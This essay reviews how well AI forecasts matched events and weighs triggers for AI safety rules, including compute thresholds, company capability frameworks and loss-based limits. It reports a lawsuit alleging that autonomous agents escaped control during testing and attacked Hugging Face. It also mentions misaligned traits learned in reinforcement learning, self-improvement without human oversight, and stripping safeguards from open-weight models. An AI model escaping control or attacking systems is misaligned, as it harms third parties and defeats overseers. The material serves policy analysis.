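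A person who can do a laboratory task still has to obtain materials, avoid detection and want to cause harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how gains in laboratory skill would affect the risk of an outbreak. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift.

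A fivefold increase in one skill can merely double the risk if most of the risk comes from elsewhere. For example, if a quarter of today's risk comes from people held back only by a lack of laboratory skill, multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and nobody can check their forecasts against a long record because such events are so rare.

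The step from test to harm is shorter in cyber security, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection, and a model can run many attempts at once. At $168 per run, cost would stop few criminals. Restricted access would stop more, as long as safeguards hold and companies don't release the weights of the strongest models. But AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. AISI cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

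### Could a general index replace these tests?

Dangerous-capability tests are expensive and quickly go out of date, so it would help if a composite index such as ECI could predict their results. There is some reason to think it could in cyber security. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. Claude Mythos was also well ahead of the trend on a general composite of benchmarks, so someone watching only that composite would have had a reason to worry.

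The prediction would still be rough. Suppose models appeared evenly over four years, general ability rose steadily, and an index had a correlation of 0.9 with cyber ability. Even with this very high correlation, the typical error would be six or seven months of progress, about as large as Mythos Preview's entire lead. A developer could use an index to judge that a model is probably near a dangerous level, but not whether it has reached that level.

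Biology is less predictable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes uplift there as ambiguous, uneven and different at each stage of the work. Even specialised question sets predicted laboratory results poorly, since models that outscored most virologists gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. An index of programming and mathematics tests skills even less related to laboratory work.

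A general index is more useful for deciding when to test. It is cheap to update, so a developer could watch it during training and begin expensive trials as soon as a model scores above the trend. An index made only of cyber tests, like Epoch AI's, should predict cyber ability better, but evaluators have to run those tests on each new model to calculate its score.

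## How forecasts compared with what happened

Enough AI forecasts have come due since 2022 to compare them with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly on capability tests than it did. The same pattern does not hold for the dates company leaders predicted or for forecasts about jobs and public opinion.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 30% isn't simply right or wrong, so researchers usually measure its accuracy with the Brier score:

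Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Two models did so in July 2025.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
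|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the chance is 8.6% can expect a score of 0.079 by saying so, 0.086 by saying 0%, and 0.092 by saying 20%. The logarithmic score, −ln(p) for an event that happens, is also proper but penalizes misplaced confidence more. The superforecasters score 3.77 on it and the experts 2.45, and a forecast of 0% would get an infinitely bad score.

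One bad score proves little. A good forecaster who gives 2.3% to 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks.

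| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts gave the four outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but their errors on the four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all four results.

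Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so their lead on the AI questions may not reflect better knowledge of AI.

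Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH before. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score a year later. The forecast was about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023 underestimated progress again, and AI experts did even worse. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had also underestimated benchmark progress in an earlier Metaculus tournament, even though it paid prizes for accuracy.

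### A better year for forecasters

A survey of forecasts for 2025 had more mixed results. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people around the end of 2024. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

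| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
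| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath were very accurate, but some survey respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

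People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions was not reliably linked to beliefs about long-term risk. Accurately predicting next year's scores is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### LEAP and the surprise in mathematics

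Experts on the LEAP panel made longer-range forecasts in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts forecast 90% or more. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test, which fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Faulty questions can lower a good model's score, so some of the rise in 2026 may come from the corrections. But the corrections can't explain all of the panel's error. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and models passed that a year early on the uncorrected test.

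In his review, Todd scores his own forecasts alongside everyone else's. He has an interest in the result because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also reports his failures. For example, he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86.

Most AI researchers' forecasts were further off. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was among the few who predicted this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

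LEAP's experts appear to have done better by Brier score. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This happened 14 years before the deadline, which gives the forecast a respectable score of 0.16. But the question covered only the 2040 deadline, so the score doesn't show whether an expert expected a solution in 2026 or in 2039. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

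Forecasts for programming became outdated even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, so even at the old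 rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach eight hours in early 2027.

### A forecast that lasted a month

Ajeya Cotra finished third out of 421 in the 2025 survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and about 40 hours. The longest horizon reported at that point was 4 hours and 49 minutes.

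In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In response, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. She knew the new estimate was noisy, but pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months.

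Her second guess may turn out to be too high. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range but well short of 100, though newer models may do better.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Company leaders have more often expected advances too soon. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, lists three failed predictions for 2025: Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all software code. By August 2026 Claude wrote a large majority of the code at Anthropic, but the centre describes Amodei's forecast as covering all software code, not only Anthropic's.

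AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks those three as misses, along with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one about olympiad gold was a hit. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its results are weak evidence about more careful forecasters. Todd judges the leaders less harshly, estimating that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

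Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved "no". Anyone confident of a "yes" was wrong by less than nine months. Small play-money markets gave very different odds on the same test. *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 57% chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026, while *Before what year will Al achieve 85% or higher score* implied a 27% chance of reaching 85% by then. The slightly higher threshold is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the two sets of odds may date from different months, and each market had at most a few dozen traders.

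*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, compared how long each change took with how long the scenario had allowed. It found that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75%. By October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

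Large effects of AI on employment and economic output had not appeared by October 2026, according to Todd. Most forecasters had not expected them by then, so only those who had predicted early upheaval were wrong. Use of AI at work grew slightly faster than expected. Most of the panel had forecast that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

### Trend lines against judgement

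In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. But many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well. AI progress is harder to predict this way because a forecaster has to decide which trend to extend.

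Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in November 2025 at different doubling times gives different predictions for GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at its release in September 2026.

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original long-run trend | 7 months | 12 hours |
| Models from 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 24 hours |
| Models from 2025 only | 3 months | 41 hours |

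METR's figure of about 40 hours fits the last row best, though its margin of error is too wide to exclude 24 hours. Cotra started from the long-run trend and added a little. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and that progress then followed the fast one.

Benchmark percentages need more care, because scores usually follow an S-curve. Todd admits he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Extending the log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), in a straight line allows for this. For FrontierMath, extending the rise from 24% just after o3's announcement to 40.7% a year later gives 55% for September 2026. Starting from the 2% before o3 gives 89%, much closer to the actual 94%. Nobody could have known from the scores alone whether to count o3 as part of the trend or as a single jump.

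Composite indexes let forecasters use results from other tests. In January, Cotra extended the trend in Epoch AI's index to 169 by the end of 2026, calculated that this implied about 85% on FrontierMath, and lowered that to 80% for her forecast. This was far closer than LEAP's forecasts, but the comparison overstates the index's advantage because she made her forecast after the score had reached 40%, months after the panel made theirs.

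Forecasts based on trends have also been wrong. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, language models improved from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and then o3 scored above 75%. For forecasts of about a year, the evidence favours extrapolating recent trends over unaided judgement, provided scores are not already near the maximum and the forecaster allows for a sudden change in the trend.

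### Older forecasts from compute

The best-known forecast based on compute is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a model able to transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much compute, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Her median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

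That date can't be scored yet, but the assumptions behind it can be checked. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. 80,000 Hours more recently estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third every year. Over six years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 5, while the faster rate reduces it by a factor of about 730. An error in one parameter can ruin the whole forecast, as the headline of a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten noted.

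Later forecasters used compute more loosely. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story about the period up to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said that he had been looking at Cotra's work when he predicted revenue, and that his "bureaucracies" of cooperating AI programs anticipated today's agent software.

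In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the growth of effective compute to predict AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds that models met his benchmark forecasts but that revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched for mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a March check that relied mainly on Claude for its analysis, rated revenue his clearest miss, with the best figure at $60 billion. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July, about four months after that check. If the forecast covers the industry rather than one company, it was almost exactly right.

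Extrapolating past trends has worked well for predicting the growth of compute, which has mostly kept pace with the forecast in *AI 2027*. It has worked less well for predicting when particular abilities will arrive, because that also requires knowing how much compute each ability needs.

### Why early results favour the optimists

Suppose forecasters name 2030 as the median date for 100 milestones, and they are perfectly calibrated, so half will arrive before then and half after. By the end of 2026, perhaps 15 have arrived, and the forecasters appear to have underestimated the pace of progress on all 15. Cases where they overestimated it can't be identified until 2030 has passed. A reviewer in 2026 would therefore find 15 errors in one direction and none in the other, even though the forecasters had no bias.

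This applies to the AI Impacts date of 2054 and to LEAP's forecasts for 2030. It doesn't apply to questions whose deadline has passed, such as those in the 2022 tournament, so the tournament is better evidence that people underestimated progress.

The choice of what to forecast also biases the record. People like to forecast benchmarks because a published score settles the question, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. Broader collections of forecasts look less one-sided. State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, including folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that, overall, the researchers had got the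 pace "just right".

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

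## Choosing a trigger for rules and safety measures

A trigger is a measured value or event that puts a legal duty or safety measure into effect. It leaves less room for error than a forecast, which can be corrected the next month, because a small mistake can let a dangerous model be released untested or make a company do months of unnecessary work. A useful trigger gives notice in time to act, is hard to game, and corresponds closely to the risk it is meant to control.

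### Why a good forecasting signal can make a bad trigger

A trigger has to leave people time to respond, whereas forecasters can still learn about the trend from a late signal. Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place before its models reach a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and needs four months to test a model and build the safeguards. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.2 in that time, so the developer would have to set the trigger at about 18 hours. That is above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its own measurements unreliable in May 2026.

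Goodhart's law also matters more for a trigger than for a forecast, because companies gain by keeping the measure from reaching the level that imposes duties on them. A prediction market would be an especially poor trigger, because a company might postpone an expensive duty by betting a few thousand dollars to move the price in a thinly traded market.

Some signals are accurate and hard to fake but don't measure how much harm a model could do. Auditors can check a company's revenue, for example, but a profitable model may be harmless, and a model with no customers can still cause harm inside the company that built it.

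Training compute is known early and is hard to hide, but it only loosely predicts how dangerous a model is. Dangerous-capability tests measure the danger much more directly, but their results come late and depend on how hard the testers try. Legislators have mostly used compute as the trigger, while companies have mostly used capabilities.

### Compute thresholds in law

The United States set an early compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union and California now have the best-known thresholds.

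| Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| EU guidelines: about 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act: more than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, incident reports and protection against theft |
| California's SB 53: more than 10^26 FLOP | A transparency report when the company releases the model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
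| SB 53: more than 10^26 FLOP, from a company with yearly revenue above $500 million | Also a published safety framework that the company must follow, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk |

The EU presumes that a model above its 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk, meaning risk of serious harm across the EU. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

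Under SB 53, large developers write their own frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no limit on a model's capabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

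### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the best-known defence of these laws in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is easy to quantify, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it. A compute threshold also excludes almost everyone who doesn't need regulating. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million hours on an H100 chip. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that costs about $17 million, far more than most universities and small firms can afford, and 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much.

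Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to find the models that deserve a closer look. They think regulators should then use capability tests and other evidence, not compute, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Sara Hooker is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since better data, post-training and extra compute when the model is used can all make a small model stronger than an older, larger one. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date. She would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

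Progress since then supports her on this point. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so a Claude model could advance the frontier without legally being a "frontier model". Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but another company might not. A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

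backslashN is more worried about international agreements. Some proposals would let companies publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, many more clusters are large enough.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws relied too heavily on pretraining when its returns seemed to be falling and companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining has since recovered, but compute thresholds remain flawed because efficiency gains now let a developer train a better model with less compute.

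The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and consider test results, autonomy and the number of users when it designates a model. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 2027.

California may also add rules that depend on what AI does. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November, under which the state would write baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, which the proposal describes as a model designing its successor without human input. Such a cap targets the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but someone would have to define how little human involvement counts as "without human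 input".

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The table is based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

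| Company | Main areas | What follows when a model reaches a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cyber attack, AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Protection against misuse and theft, and a public report on the remaining risk |
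| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Protection against theft, and a review of the case for safety before release |

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a threshold works in practice. Under the company's policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic ran several tests, including a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%.

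After the trial, Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though the trial had not proved this. It applied the stricter protections as a precaution. Separate programs called classifiers checked conversations for dangerous biological and chemical content. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal, and required more than one person to approve access to them.

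Acting when a company can't rule out a danger is sensible, but this trigger becomes less useful as models reach the top scores on the tests. If every new model passes every test, they all set off the trigger, and it no longer helps identify which models need the most protection.

### Vague wording and self-assessment

The policy that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 did not define how much help counted as "significant". OpenAI's "High" level for biology similarly depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. Two careful evaluators could see the same trial and disagree about whether a model had reached either threshold.

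More exact definitions can also be hard to apply. Google DeepMind's first threshold for AI research gives a doubling of the pace of progress as an example, and Anthropic has asked whether AI could compress two years of earlier progress into one. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The companies' baselines cover different years from METR's, but even with identical baselines, that range is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled.

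One of OpenAI's signs of "Critical" self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. At that speed, a company that waited three months to confirm the trend would have built about three more generations of models by then.

Developers also judge their own results. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber attack and still released it in September 2026. The April 2025 framework required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Much therefore depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that they were.

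Companies have also loosened their frameworks as models improved. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise to stop training if it could not first put the required safeguards in place, partly because it thought that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

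Some revision is reasonable, because companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them. A change that a company makes before it sees a model's results, with reasons that outsiders can examine, is easier to trust than one made a week before a release.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposed a different kind of trigger on 22 November 2026. Developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. He said "We must establish a stopping point" in a later interview, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

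Loss has advantages as a trigger. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, so its researchers know how loss behaves. A developer can measure it repeatedly during training and stop a run at the limit. Unlike compute, loss also reflects improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason. In the same collection of reactions, Cotra calls it a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes.

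There would be little time to agree on a trigger. At the rate METR estimated for 2026, OpenAI's internal models would go from 0.732 in November to 0.70 in about two and a half months. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.70.

If a rule lets companies cross a limit once they meet a condition, both the limit and the condition need a measure. Researchers can calculate loss to three decimal places, but they have no comparable scale for how well a company understands its models. If companies chose an easy milestone, they could meet it without understanding their models well, and then continue past the limit. Lorica argues that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

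### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports his example of GPT-4o and o1, which both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Any limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models as equally advanced.

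The second drawback is that developers can change the loss through choices about training and formatting. Suppose a rule applies to models with a loss below 0.70, and a model has reached 0.69. If its developer changes how it splits text, so that the same passage contains 2% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises to 0.704. The model predicts the passage exactly as well as before, but the rule no longer applies to it. Reporting loss per byte would remove this loophole, but a developer could still raise the loss by making the model worse at some unimportant kind of text.

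Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". During RL, a model may learn to get high scores in ways its developer didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to measure which pressures in RL make misaligned traits more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. Kaplan's worry is plausible, but nobody yet knows how much the extra RL would increase the danger.

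A limit would also slow progress less than it seems to. Ivanov estimates that it could at most halve the pace, if the trend in open-weight models also holds for closed ones. A year under the limit would still bring about six months of progress (95% interval four to nine months), and more if companies moved their effort into RL. Lorica relays a related concern from Anthropic that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit was lifted.

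Kaplan proposes using several measures together, with evaluators inside the companies and independent testers outside. He adds that scrutiny from regulators might discourage gaming. His proposal partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint, made four days earlier, that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete alternative.

A trigger that uses several measures also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose three measures each have an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. If any one alarm is enough to stop training, the system detects 99% of dangers but raises a false alarm 27% of the time. If all three must agree, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but the system detects only 51% of dangers. Companies under commercial pressure will probably prefer the second rule.

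Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would measure loss for itself, and The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essay named no outside verifier. Outside access would address this problem, which changing the metric can't. Apollo Research has since announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI, so the two companies may be closer on outside access than their essays suggest.

Kaplan's objections are strong against using loss as the only limit, but they matter less if a fall in loss only prompts a closer look. Mowshowitz points out that how loss changes within one family of models is informative even when nobody can compare loss across companies. A developer could agree to run all its dangerous-capability tests whenever loss fell by a set amount. At worst, a misleading figure would then lead to testing at the wrong time.

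### A delay without a trigger

On 30 November 2026, between the two essays, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that their company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

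Discretion like this lets a company act on a worry that no formula covers. But competitors can't rely on it, and outsiders can't predict when the company will use it again or tell whether the company would have waited anyway. Amodei's delay also has a planned date for training to begin, whereas Pachocki's limits would hold until oversight had improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Amodei's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues.

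An incident would be a clearer trigger, but it would come later. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. In one of the alleged cases, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days. If the allegations are true, a rule based on incidents could have taken effect at many points, but only after something had gone wrong.

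Governments could impose a delay themselves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the United States could do so with little preparation. Under its proposal, the government would first temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and later move to more precise but more difficult measures. Officials would not need to find a perfect trigger, but they would still have to decide when to start the pause and what would justify ending it.

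### Using inputs to choose whom to test

A two-stage trigger uses each kind of signal for the purpose it suits best. An input such as compute determines which models need testing, and the test results determine which safeguards those models need. The AI Act partly works this way, since a company whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds.

An earlier version of Anthropic's internal policy used a similar design, requiring a new round of assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Google DeepMind sets the alert level for its early-warning tests below the threshold for dangerous capability, which leaves time for more thorough testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyber attack in 2025, but DeepMind concluded after further tests that the model had not reached the threshold.

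The first stage has to err toward sending models for testing, because a model it misses never gets tested. In a hypothetical year, developers release 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The number of models that each first-stage rule sends for testing is invented for illustration.

| First-stage rule | Dangerous models tested | Harmless models tested | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
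|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold | 18 | 60 | 14 | 3 |
| Low compute threshold | 20 | 230 | 16 | 12 |
| High compute threshold, or a high score on a cheap general index | 19 | 71 | 15 | 4 |

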